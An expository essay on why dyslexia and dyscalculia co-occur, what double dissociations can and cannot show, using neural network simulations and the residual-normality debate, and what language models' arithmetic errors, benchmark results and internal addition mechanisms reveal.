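Dyslexia and dyscalculia often occur in the same child, which researchers call comorbidity. Moll, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Comorbidity of Learning Disorders*, report that estimates of the overlap range from 11% to 70%, depending on the tests and cut-offs. Dowker cites a study that found the two disorders together four times as often as chance would predict. This should not happen if their causes are unrelated, but a single shared cause would make it hard to explain why many children have only one of the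 disorders.

The usual explanation is the multiple-deficit account, in which each disorder has several possible causes, some of them shared. Shared risk factors, such as poor language or working memory, explain why the disorders often occur together, while risk factors specific to one disorder, such as a phonological deficit in dyslexia, explain why a person can have one without another.

An invented example shows that a few causes are enough to produce both patterns. Suppose that 6% of children have a weakness in number that causes dyscalculia, 6% have a weakness in handling speech sounds that causes dyslexia, and 2% have a third weakness that causes both. The three weaknesses occur independently. Among 10,000 children, the numbers would be roughly as follows.

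| Disorder | Children |
|---|---|
| Dyscalculia only | 553 |
| Dyslexia only | 553 |
| Both | 235 |
| Both, if the two disorders were unrelated | 62 |

The disorders occur together almost four times as often as chance would predict, yet most children with either one do not have the other. A researcher could easily find a child with dyscalculia who reads well and a child with dyslexia who calculates well. This double dissociation would correctly show that a narrow weakness can cause each disorder, but it would not reveal the shared weakness that causes both disorders in 200 of the children. Moll and colleagues stress that real risk factors are more complicated, because they interact and make a disorder more likely without guaranteeing it.

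Recent researchers mostly accept that dyscalculia has both narrow and general causes. *Specificity, Co-Occurrence, and Growth* (2025) says that evidence increasingly points to both in learning disabilities. Dowker agrees, but argues that general weaknesses cannot be the whole explanation, because some people have severe trouble with mathematics and no other apparent deficit. She thinks failures in number-specific abilities probably play a significant part. The studies above support her view for some children, particularly severe cases, but not the claim that a faulty number module causes dyscalculia in general.

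The shared causes are less clear. Snowling, Moll and Hulme (2021), in *Language difficulties are a shared risk*, found that poor language was associated with reading disorder, mathematics disorder and the combination of the two. But in the 2009 study by Landerl and colleagues, children with both disorders had both the phonological deficit and the number deficit, as if two separate disorders had happened to occur together. In the invented example, by contrast, only about 35 of the 235 children with both disorders would have both narrow weaknesses. A shared cause could still explain these findings if it acted earlier, by making both narrow deficits more likely. Snowling and colleagues suggest that some of the same genes may raise the risk of both disorders. If so, deficits in number and in speech sounds could each be narrow, and could occur separately in many children, but still have a common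 origin.

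## Does a double dissociation prove that there are separate mechanisms?

A double dissociation does not prove that two abilities have separate mechanisms. It does disprove a rival explanation, which is that both abilities draw on one general resource and some people simply have less of it. Suppose that Ann's and Ben's scores on tasks A and B depend on how much they have of a resource r, and that having more of it never lowers either score. If Ann beats Ben at A, she must have more of the resource, since with the same amount or less she could not have scored higher. But then she must do at least as well as Ben at B. In symbols, where f and g turn an amount of the resource into scores on A and B:

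f(r of Ann) > f(r of Ben), so r of Ann > r of Ben, so g(r of Ann) ≥ g(r of Ben)

Ben therefore cannot be better than Ann at B, no matter how hard the tasks are or how suddenly scores drop as the resource runs out. If he is better, and the differences are too large to be luck, they must differ in something besides that resource.

The argument assumes that more of the resource never lowers a score. Caution, for example, can raise one score and lower another. Suppose that Ann and Ben are equally good at arithmetic, but Ann checks every answer twice. She will make fewer errors in an untimed test and he will finish more problems in a minute, so their scores cross over even though they differ only in caution.

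In 1988 the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern, called a reversed association, to deal with such cases. It requires a crossover and a second comparison in which whoever does better at A also does better at B. If caution always raised one score and lowered the other, nobody could beat anyone else at both. Finding both results therefore rules out any single process, provided that each score moves in only one direction as the process gets stronger.

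Dunn and Kirsner (2003) returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* Kadlec and van Rooij responded in *Beyond Existence* by working out how much depends on the proviso that each score only rises or only falls as the underlying process increases. Without it, even a reversed association can't rule out a single process, since a little caution might improve a score and more might lower it by using up the time on checking. But if more of the process helps with both tasks, an ordinary crossover is enough to rule out a single process. That is a reasonable assumption about working memory and dyscalculia, because it is hard to see how a better memory would make anyone worse at sums.

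Kadlec and van Rooij also found a mistake in Dunn and Kirsner's 1988 conclusion that a reversed association requires two processes that vary independently. In their counterexample, one process has strength p and the other has strength −p², so strengthening the first always weakens the second. The score on A is the sum of the two, p − p², and the score on B is 1 − p², which depends only on the second process.

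| p | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

People with p at 0.1 and 0.5 rank in opposite orders on the two tasks, while people with p at 0.5 and 0.8 rank in the same order on both. This is a reversed association, even though p alone determines performance on both tasks. A single cause can therefore produce opposite profiles if it helps one process at the expense of another.

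### Other ways to get opposite deficits

Shallice, who explained in 1988 why a crossover is necessary, did not think it was sufficient. Davies describes several alternatives that Shallice left open. One is that both tasks use the same two mechanisms but depend on them to different degrees. Suppose task A needs 70% of the first mechanism's normal capacity and 30% of the second's, and task B needs 30% and 70%. A person who loses half of the first mechanism will fail A and pass B, and a person who loses half of the second will do the opposite, even though neither mechanism is used for only one task.

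Some abilities do not divide into distinct mechanisms. In Shallice's example, one patient sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another sees at 15 but not at 9. It would make little sense to say that the brain has separate visual systems for 9 and 15 degrees. Even when a system has distinct parts, opposite deficits may be a poor guide to them. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* argues this from a study that systematically damaged a simple electrical system.

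In 1995 David Plaut demonstrated the problem using an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. Some patients read concrete words, such as "table", much better than abstract ones, such as "truth", and Elizabeth Warrington had described a patient with the reverse pattern. Together, these patterns would suggest that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately. Plaut's network learned to produce a word's meaning from its spelling. One set of connections produced a rough version of the meaning, and a loop of other connections then refined it. Concrete words had more features of meaning for the loop to use, so the network came to rely on the loop more for those words.

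Davies reports that when Plaut removed 20% of the connections that produced the rough version in the trained network, the damage severely impaired abstract words but largely spared concrete ones, because the loop could still repair them. Removing 70% of the connections in the loop impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Every connection had helped to process both kinds of word. Someone who inferred from the scores alone that the network had two different parts would have been right, but probably wrong about what the parts did.

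Opposite deficits can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that these deficits may be just the two ends of a bell curve. If researchers damage many copies of one network at random, a few copies will lose mostly one skill and a few will lose mostly another. In a 2006 experiment that Davies describes, Plunkett and Bandelow trained a network to form plurals and past tenses. They then removed a random 1% of its connections, 13,720 times, starting from an undamaged copy each time. They counted a skill as intact if it kept at least 95% of its original accuracy, and as impaired if it kept no more than half. Regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired in 126 of the copies, and the reverse was true in one copy.

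From these figures, Davies estimates that two copies chosen at random would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for two patients with opposite deficits if nobody searched for them. But neuropsychologists publish cases because they are striking, and anyone who searched all 13,720 copies would have found the pair. The value of a double dissociation as evidence depends on how many cases researchers looked through to find it, which is hard to know when the cases come from different clinics over several decades.

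In Plunkett and Bandelow's network, one pattern was more than a hundred times as common as the other, an imbalance that a theory of separate mechanisms gives no particular reason to expect. The double dissociation between number and language is also unbalanced, because patients like IH, who kept arithmetic and lost language, are much rarer than patients like CG. This makes it slightly less convincing evidence for separate mechanisms, although the imbalance could also reflect which parts of the brain strokes and dementia usually damage.

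### Regular and irregular verbs

Psychologists have argued about these questions mainly over the English past tense. Steven Pinker proposed that people form regular past tenses, such as "liked", with a rule and retrieve irregular ones, such as "went", from memory. He cited two groups of children as evidence. Those with specific language impairment, a difficulty in learning language, seemed to have particular trouble with the rule. Those with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition in which people often speak fluently despite a low IQ, seemed to apply the rule freely but have trouble with irregular verbs. Pinker called this a genetic double dissociation.

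McClelland and Lupyan (2003), in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced the same kind of pattern in a network with only one mechanism. The network turned the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. All verbs passed through the same layer of units, and training adjusted the connections until the network got every verb right. McClelland and Lupyan then trained two more versions, each with a different problem from the start.

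| Network | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed before training | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending goes unheard 60% of the time during training | 38% | 97% |

Removing connections affected irregular verbs more because the network has to use several sounds together to form their past tenses. The past tense of "hide" is "hid", but the past tense of "guide" is "guided", so the vowel and final consonant alone do not determine the past tense. Regular verbs were far more numerous and all followed one pattern, which even a sparse network could mostly learn.

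The other network simulated a child who has trouble hearing the ending of "liked", which is only a faint "t". McClelland and Lupyan deleted the ending 60% of the time from the correct answers they gave the network in training, so it received "like" as the past tense of "like" more often than "liked". This did almost no harm to irregular verbs, which do not have the ending.

Each impaired network does better than the other on one kind of verb, so together they meet the strict definition of a double dissociation. This correctly rules out a single resource as the explanation, because one network had too few connections and the other had faulty examples. But neither had a damaged mechanism for regular or irregular verbs, because the networks have no separate mechanisms for them. The second network's structure was intact. Similarly, two AI systems could have opposite strengths and weaknesses because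 they learned from different data, even if their internal organisation was identical.

McClelland and Lupyan do not claim that real children are like this. They expect a real hearing problem to affect some irregular verbs too, which would make the contrast less extreme. Their result shows that inferring separate mechanisms from opposite deficits can be wrong, but not how often it is.

Researchers dispute the evidence from the children. According to Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, a larger study of Williams syndrome found that the special difficulty with irregular verbs disappeared once the researchers allowed for delayed language, because all children master irregular verbs later than regular ones. Harald Clahsen and Christine Temple reanalysed the data and maintained that the difficulty was real. In *Williams syndrome and specific language impairment do not support claims for developmental double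 dissociations*, Stojanovik, Perkins and Howard (2004) rejected the double dissociation.

### Damage before and after learning

Developmental cases also require the assumption of residual normality, that everything outside the deficit has developed as usual. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith tested how much the timing of damage matters using a network that learned the past tenses of 500 invented verbs. They damaged it in the same ways either before training, as in a developmental disorder, or afterwards, as in a brain injury.

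| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | Removing 80% left regular verbs about 90% correct | Removing just 2.5% had the same effect |
| Adding random noise to the units' activity | A small amount prevented all learning | The network still got some verbs right with more than three times as much noise |
| Making the units react more sharply to small changes in input | Little effect | Irregular verbs fell from 100% to 30%, and regular verbs only slightly |

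Removing connections from a trained network destroys what it has learned, because its knowledge is stored in them, but an untrained network can still learn with the connections that remain. Noise does more harm to an untrained network, which never gets a clear example to learn from, than to a trained one, which can tolerate a good deal of it.

The bottom row matters most for double dissociation. Damage after training produced a large selective deficit, while the same damage before training produced almost none, because the network adjusted to it as it learned. Networks with similar scores on regular verbs could still differ on irregular ones. One network with noise added before training got 90% of regular verbs and 69% of irregular verbs right, while another with noise added after training got 87% and 79%.

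Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith then built a network with two routes from input to output. The direct route was a single set of connections, and the indirect route passed through 20 intermediate units, which let it learn more complicated patterns. They did not assign either route to a type of verb, but by the end of training, regular verbs depended more on the direct route and irregular verbs more on the indirect one, although both routes contributed to both types.

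When one route was damaged before training, the healthy route took over some of its work and became worse at its own, whereas residual normality predicts that the healthy route would develop its usual speciality. The remaining route could not fully compensate when the indirect route was removed completely. The network still learned regular verbs fairly well but did badly on most irregular ones.

For comparison, they trained a version whose direct route could learn only regular verbs and whose indirect route could learn only irregular ones. Residual normality held in this version because neither route could take over from the other. When they damaged the indirect route before training, both versions had similar scores, good on regular verbs and poor on irregular ones. The good scores came from a normal direct route in the version with fixed roles, but from two abnormally developed routes working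 together in the other. A psychologist who had only the scores could not have told whether the direct route had developed normally.

When the damage came after training, this difficulty largely disappeared. The routes had already specialised, so a selective deficit reflected at least a partial division of labour in both versions. Adults such as CG and IH are therefore better evidence for separate mechanisms than children with similar profiles. For the same reason, pairing a developmental case such as Paul, who misread numbers, with an acquired case such as IH, who could still read them, gives weaker evidence than pairing two acquired cases.

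Residual normality is more plausible when two mechanisms do very different kinds of work. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith give the example of a network that learned to reach for moving objects, using one channel to track an object's position and another to identify the object. Neither channel could easily have compensated for the other, because an object's colour and shape are almost no help in working out its position. If the sense of quantity and verbal memory are as different as some researchers think, they too might not easily compensate for each other.

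### Karmiloff-Smith's critique and the replies to it

Annette Karmiloff-Smith spent much of her career arguing against using adult neuropsychology to explain children. In 2003 she, Gaia Scerif and Daniel Ansari published a three-page article in *Cortex* whose title calls double dissociations in developmental disorders "theoretically misconceived, empirically dubious". Her other work explains both criticisms.

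The theoretical objection is that a child does not start out with an adult's specialised mechanisms. In *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders*, Karmiloff-Smith (1998) accepts that biology constrains the mind from birth, but thinks these constraints are initially less detailed and less specific to particular abilities. In *The Clue Is in the Genes . . . Or Is It?*, Karmiloff-Smith (2002) writes that an adult's specialised systems for faces or language may be the result of development and not its starting point. If so, a disorder present from birth would change the process that creates these systems, and would be unlikely to remove one and leave the others untouched.

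The empirical objection is that apparently spared abilities often turn out to be unusual. People with Williams syndrome score in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition, so some researchers concluded that this ability develops normally. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith report that participants with the syndrome did better with faces they could identify from a single feature than with faces they had to identify from the arrangement of features. The comparison group showed no such difference. A researcher who assumed residual normality would have had no reason to look beyond the test score.

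The choice of comparison can create a similar illusion. Good language in an adult with an IQ of 58 is much less surprising if the adult has a mental age of nine, because nine-year-olds normally speak very well. If we consider only the IQ, the same adult seems to show that language is separate from intelligence.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith also describe a genetic mutation that shows how a widespread fault can have a narrow effect. Half the members of a Costa Rican family went deaf, starting at about the age of ten. The gene involved helps to assemble actin, a protein that keeps cells rigid throughout the body, although newspapers reported it as a gene for hearing. Most cells could tolerate the slight difference the mutation made, but the hair cells of the ear are so sensitive to a loss of rigidity that they eventually failed. A child's difficulty with arithmetic could likewise come from a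 general weakness that other abilities can withstand. A second person with the opposite pattern would show that this weakness cannot explain both cases, but it could still be the right explanation for the first.

Nancy Jackson and Max Coltheart replied by distinguishing between proximal and distal causes. A proximal cause is what is wrong with a person's mental system now, and a distal cause is what made it that way, such as genes, injury or poor teaching. They think researchers can identify the proximal cause without knowing the distal one, so models of adult reading can help describe a child's difficulties.

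They also deny that this requires residual normality. They expect a child who is weak in one method of reading to develop the other less well too. Most poor readers should then have trouble with both familiar irregular words and invented words, as studies have found. Arithmetic seems to be similar, since most children with dyscalculia have problems with both facts and procedures.

The distinction is sound, and a description of what a child can and cannot do is useful whatever caused it. But the networks with two routes show that test scores may not be enough to establish even the proximal cause. When tested, these networks had similar scores but different faults, apart from any difference in their history. Researchers would have to find out how each network produced its correct answers.

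In their commentary on Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's article, Temple and Clahsen defended residual normality. They pointed to people with dyscalculia who know up to 95% of their number facts despite pervasive trouble with procedures. They also explained face recognition in Williams syndrome differently. Ordinary children first recognise faces from individual features and later learn to use the arrangement of those features as well, so people with Williams syndrome may have a normal system with one part missing.

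Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith answered that people with Williams syndrome show different brain activity from controls even when they process faces feature by feature. People with autism also tend to use this method, and their brain activity differs from that of both groups. This makes it doubtful that what remains in Williams syndrome is an ordinary component, though unusual brain activity does not by itself prove a different mental operation. A score of 95% on the number facts is good evidence that someone can produce the answers, but they may not recall them as other people do.

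Franck Ramus offered better evidence for residual normality from research on dyslexia. He and his colleagues gave 16 adults with dyslexia and 16 controls ten hours of tests. All the adults with dyslexia had trouble with the sounds of words. Ten also had problems with hearing, four with movement and two with vision, but five performed normally on every test of these other abilities. Since the researchers had deliberately looked for additional deficits, it is hard to attribute those five people's normal results to superficial testing. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that the five might have started with unusually good visual or motor skills, which hid the effects of a wider problem. That is possible, but it needs evidence from studies that follow children as they grow up, which neither side had.

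Ramus thought that a deficit in speech sounds could leave vision and movement intact, but that methods of reading within the same child could not develop independently. His opponents agreed that residual normality becomes less likely as the proposed division becomes finer. If this is right, a developmental double dissociation between number and reading is easier to interpret than one between number facts and procedures, which a child learns together and uses in the same problems.

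In *Developmental Disorders and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Machery argues that developmental disorders do provide evidence about the ordinary mind. Machery takes the brain's plasticity, its ability to reorganise itself after damage, as a sign that development is robust, because children can acquire roughly normal abilities despite an abnormal brain. This counts against the idea that any early injury will produce a completely different mental organisation. Critics often cite the same plasticity as a reason to doubt that developmental disorders provide such evidence.

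Machery concedes that abilities that develop in unusual parts of the brain often work in unusual ways, so the result is only "quasi-normal". That is most of what Karmiloff-Smith needs for her objection to inferences from test scores. But plasticity also gives a reason to take developmental dissociations seriously. If the rest of the brain can compensate for many early problems, a severe deficit that persists into adulthood suggests that something was hard to replace. For example, the network without an indirect route compensated as far as it could and still failed at most irregular verbs. The deficit revealed a limit on what the remaining route could learn, but not a mechanism that handled only irregular verbs.

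### What a double dissociation is still worth

Davies thinks that the critics have refuted a claim that few neuropsychologists made. No scientific observation logically guarantees the theory that explains it, and a double dissociation is evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. The memory researcher Alan Baddeley similarly considered the method useful but not conclusive. On this account, simulations matter because they provide serious alternatives to the obvious explanation.

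Davies illustrates the weighing with invented numbers. Suppose one theory is that a single system handles all past tenses, and another is that regular and irregular verbs have separate systems. If there is a single system, any two patients have a one in 1,000 chance of showing opposite deficits. If there are two systems, there is an even chance that they are in different parts of the brain, and an even chance that the patients' injuries are in different places. When both are true, the chance of opposite deficits rises to one in ten. Averaged over all the possibilities under the two-system theory, the chance is 2.55%, or 25.5 times as high as under the single-system theory.

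A double dissociation would therefore multiply the odds in favour of two systems by 25.5. Someone who had thought the theories equally likely should now strongly favour two systems. But someone with good reasons to start at 100 to 1 against two systems should still put the odds at about 4 to 1 against. If scans also showed that the injuries were in different places, as Teuber's original definition required, the factor would be 50.5. These factors depend entirely on the invented numbers. In a developmental case, doubts about residual normality would make the factor smaller, because opposite deficits would be less surprising in a system without separate mechanisms.

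Despite all these objections, a double dissociation still rules out a single resource as the explanation, and this conclusion does not depend on residual normality. In each of the simulated double dissociations, the opposite cases differed in more than the severity of one fault. McClelland and Lupyan's networks had different problems, Plaut damaged different connections, and even Plunkett and Bandelow's random damage hit different places. Researchers go wrong when they name the mechanisms after the tasks they happened to use.

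The opposite arithmetic difficulties of SW and HM are therefore still good evidence that a single general weakness doesn't explain both cases. They are much weaker evidence that the brain has separate mechanisms for number facts and procedures, or that either person's better skill had developed normally.

Researchers can investigate that last question by looking at how people get correct answers. Charles, the graduate who struggled with simple subtraction, could choose the larger of two digits, but only his response times suggested that he was counting to do so. A test that recorded only accuracy might have classified this ability as spared.

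## What do the arithmetic errors of language models look like?

A language model's wrong answers can show something about how it adds, much as Charles's response times showed how he compared digits. Bie and colleagues had six models write only the answer to each sum, then compared the mistakes with the answers that particular faults would produce. Two faults accounted for most of the mistakes. In a misalignment error, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns, as if one number had shifted sideways. In a borderline carry error, it carries when a column comes to 9 or fails to carry when a column comes to 10.

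A language model can get the sum 555,555 + 123,456 wrong in both ways. The hundreds column comes to 10 (5 + 4 and a carried 1), and the thousands column comes to 9.

| What goes wrong | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 679,011 |
| The second number sits one column too far right | 5,679,006 |
| The hundreds column comes to 10, but the model does not carry | 678,011 |
| The thousands column comes to 9, but the model carries anyway | 689,011 |

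Misaligned numbers and carry errors account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Of the two, Claude mostly made carry errors, while the other models mostly misaligned the numbers. These labels are fairly reliable because random errors would rarely fit them. To count as misaligned, an answer had to match the first six digits of the shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. The test for carry errors is looser, but a random wrong digit would pass it only about 2% of the time.

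Neither fault involves a forgotten number fact. A model that took 7 + 5 to be 13 would make mistakes in all sorts of columns, but the first wrong digit was most often off by one and next to a column that added up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues do not compare these errors with dyscalculia, but in this respect the models seem more like SW, who knew number facts but could not carry out procedures, than like HM. Misalignment also resembles the errors of CM, the young man who wrote the right digits in the wrong places.

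### Tokens and slips

The size of the shift in a misalignment error depends on how the model's tokens divide a number. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokens group digits in threes, usually shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use a separate token for each digit, usually shifted it by one. A model would make these errors if it matched a token in one number with the neighbour of the corresponding token in the other. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end.

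Tokens are probably not the whole explanation, because the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall. Lining up the digits is also not enough for reliable addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small model, GPT-2, that learned from sums of up to six digits laid out column by column. It got 99.5% right at those lengths, 58% with one or two more digits, and 1.4% with three or four more.

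Borderline carries behave more like coin tosses. Suppose that a model gets each of them wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others, and makes no other mistakes. Its chance of getting a sum with n borderline carries right is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so adding two 100-digit numbers involves about 20 borderline carries. If a model gets each of these wrong 1% of the time, its chance of a correct answer is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With a 5% error rate, the chance falls to about 36%.

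To test whether slips are independent, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and counted how many carries each model got right before its first mistake. If slips are independent and p is the chance of a slip at each carry, the chance of getting exactly i carries right first is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts fitted this formula well for Gemma 3 and roughly for most of the others, although several models slipped less often at the last carry than it predicts.

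These models mostly slipped where the carry was a close call, which suggests a problem related to carrying. Random slips would also have produced wrong digits in easy columns. Independent slips would still fit a domain-general deficit, the kind of unreliability that would also cause errors in a long contract. A general weakness may show only in the tasks most sensitive to it, just as the Costa Rican family's faulty actin affected only their hearing. Sums alone cannot separate these explanations, so a model would also have to be tested on close calls of the same kind in a task without numbers.

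### Accuracy in late 2026

The models that Bie and colleagues tested are now out of date. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested newer ones on 31 October 2026 with 100 sums and 120 multiplications. The models could reason in writing for up to 32,768 tokens before they answered, and the described setup includes no calculator or code execution. The table shows how many correct answers five of the models gave.

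| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 |

With written reasoning, the leading models now add numbers of up to 100 digits very reliably. A score of 60 out of 60 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, but GPT-6.1 Sol's results on longer sums suggest that its rate is much lower. Across all its sums, it added 28,800 columns and got three answers wrong, or about one wrong answer per 10,000 columns.

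The remaining errors are hard to notice. Those from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were all finished answers that looked just like correct ones, but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single wrong digit could be a slip, and hundreds suggest that the model lost its place, but Mohsenvand does not classify the errors.

Other failures occurred because the model reached the token limit before it finished, including nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors. Two open-weight models (models anyone can download) had similar scores on the 220 problems, with 152 correct for GLM-5.3 and 156 for Gemma 4 31B. But 63 of GLM-5.3's 68 failures were unfinished replies, whereas 46 of Gemma's 64 were finished and wrong. Reaching the token limit is a general limitation, and GLM-5.3 might have added correctly if it had been able to continue.

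Written reasoning does not help every model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny model by current standards, got 23 of the 220 problems right when it answered directly but only 3 when it reasoned first, because it usually used up its tokens before reaching an answer. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) also reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older small model, was less accurate on longer sums, whether or not it wrote out its working.

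*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 with minimal and high reasoning on a test that combined 44 tasks and number formats, such as adding fractions or comparing decimals. Extra reasoning raised accuracy on unusually long numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, but lowered it on numbers of ordinary length from 92.5% to 86.4%. Overall, it used about 21 times as many tokens. Reasoning therefore resembles working on paper instead of in one's head. It helps most when there is too much to hold in mind, but the extra steps create new chances to make a mistake.

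A model that can run code does not need to add numbers itself, and its errors arise in other steps. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with this option made errors only when it did not use the code or miscopied the result. Mohsenvand trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to pass calculations to an exact procedure, and it did so in 98.9% of the cases that needed one. But it turned only 92.8% of word problems into the right calculation, and the procedure cannot correct a wrongly chosen calculation.

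Even a perfect test record would not guarantee that a model's next answer is correct. Mohsenvand proved that when each step of a calculation can read the earlier steps, as in written reasoning, for any finite set of tests there is a possible network that passes them all and fails on a longer problem.

### Sums in unfamiliar forms

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to write the same sum in different symbols. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols, so that 0 might become "u" and 9 might become "c". Anyone with the key can still add, because the rules for columns and carrying are the same.

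| Model | Ordinary digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns and have not learned the rule. The collapse does show that their skill was tied to ordinary digits. But with symbols, the model also has to translate each one, add, and translate the answer back. A person who adds well would make mistakes too, doing all this without paper. Temple used colour phrases to rule out that kind of explanation for Paul's errors. A comparable control here would require the same translation but no addition.

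Models trained to reason at length lost less accuracy, which is consistent with some of the difficulty coming from the extra work. One measure was how often a model added the digits in each position correctly. With symbols, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 73.8% to 0.8% on this measure, and a version of Llama 70B trained on a reasoning model's output fell from 68.9% to 42.9%. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

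Rewording was much less damaging. When Yan and colleagues put sums into short passages of ordinary language, the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on five-digit numbers rose from 91% to 98%. When the two numbers were swapped, some small models got one order right and the other wrong in up to 20% of pairs. Yan and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand that order does not matter, but the evidence is weakened by the models' low accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B got only 43% of sums right, so it would often succeed in one order and fail in the other by luck. Far fewer pairs showed the same mismatch in all ten attempts.

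Having a model attempt the same problem repeatedly can distinguish slips from problems it cannot solve. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested reasoning models on arithmetic in base 7, in which 10 stands for seven. On one set of multiplications, R1-14B solved 14% of the problems on its first attempt and 84% at least once in 32 attempts. It could evidently do most of the problems but usually made a slip. But if every attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve more than 99% of the problems. The other 16% must include some that were much harder for this model than the rest, so random slips don't explain all of its failures.

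The pattern of the carries matters too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compared sums in which a carry runs through every column with sums whose digits suggest a long run of carries but don't produce one. The three checkpoints got at least 96.8% of the real runs right but only 65.6% to 73.8% of the misleading ones, the opposite of what we would expect if working memory were the problem. Some of the long runs may have been too uniform to be a fair test, since they were easier than more varied sums with shorter runs. Still, the misleading sums show that a model can fail at addition because of what the digits look like, even when there is little to carry.

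### How models add

Researchers can also look inside a model while it adds. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied models that read and write a three-digit number as one token, so nothing in the input separates the hundreds, tens and units. They first looked for neurons (the simple units in a network) whose activity depended on the digits in one position. They then copied activity recorded during one sum into the model while it computed another.

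For example, while the model computes 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replace the activity of its units neurons with the activity of the same neurons during a different sum, 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons produce only the units digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed in this way 51% of the time. The equivalent swap worked 33% of the time for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the rates for addition were between 15% and 33.5%, so the neurons are only partly divided by digit position.

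About 60% of the neurons that Baeumel and colleagues examined in each layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of these groups. That many neurons can hardly be used only for arithmetic, so most of them presumably have other functions too. The model may therefore process units and hundreds fairly separately from each other without processing arithmetic separately from language. The evidence from SW and HM leaves the same question open for humans.

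The model seems to compute carries elsewhere. When the transplanted activity came from a sum with a carry from the units column, such as 347 + 415, the model usually changed the units digit and left the tens alone. It gave 572 more readily than 582, which includes the carry. If one mechanism adds the digits in a column and another works out what to carry, the second can fail while the first works normally. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind.

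Models plausibly fail on borderline carries in particular because they look only one column ahead. A model that writes one digit at a time, from left to right, has to anticipate each carry. Baeumel and colleagues found signs that one such model, Gemma 2, computes the digit it needs and perhaps the next one, to check for a carry. Looking one column ahead is enough if the digits there add up to 8 or less, which never produces a carry, or to 10 or more, which always does. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the following column. About half of all borderline carries involve such a 9. The other half should be easy for a model that looks one column ahead. A breakdown of carry errors by digit sum would therefore test this explanation, but Bie and colleagues do not give one.

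Other researchers describe the process differently. Nikankin and colleagues think models use a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 200 and 290. Lindsey and colleagues found two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. These accounts overlap more than they seem to. In Llama 3 8B, a neuron that responded to answers in the 900s was in the hundreds group, and one that responded to even answers was in the units group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics are pieces of the digit-by-digit mechanism, though they examined only a few neurons.

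A counting error also fits the idea of separate pathways. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.7 Flash had more items to count than it could manage, its answer was often exactly 100 too low, such as 197 for 297. This accounted for 32 of its 47 errors when it answered in numerals. The error was about as common when the model wrote the number in words or put spaces between the digits, so the format of the answer was probably not the cause. When asked for only the last digit of the count, the model was right 233 times out of 240, so it could apparently keep track of the last digit while losing track of the hundreds.

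### Comparing abilities across models

Bie and colleagues contrast language models' weak addition with the medals that AI systems won at mathematics competitions. But the medals went to an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Gemini called Deep Think, neither of which was among the six models they tested. Even a single dissociation requires the same system to do both tasks, so one model's proof and another model's failed sum don't show one. The test conditions also have to match. A model that can write thousands of words for a proof but only the answer for a sum can write out intermediate steps in only one of the tests.

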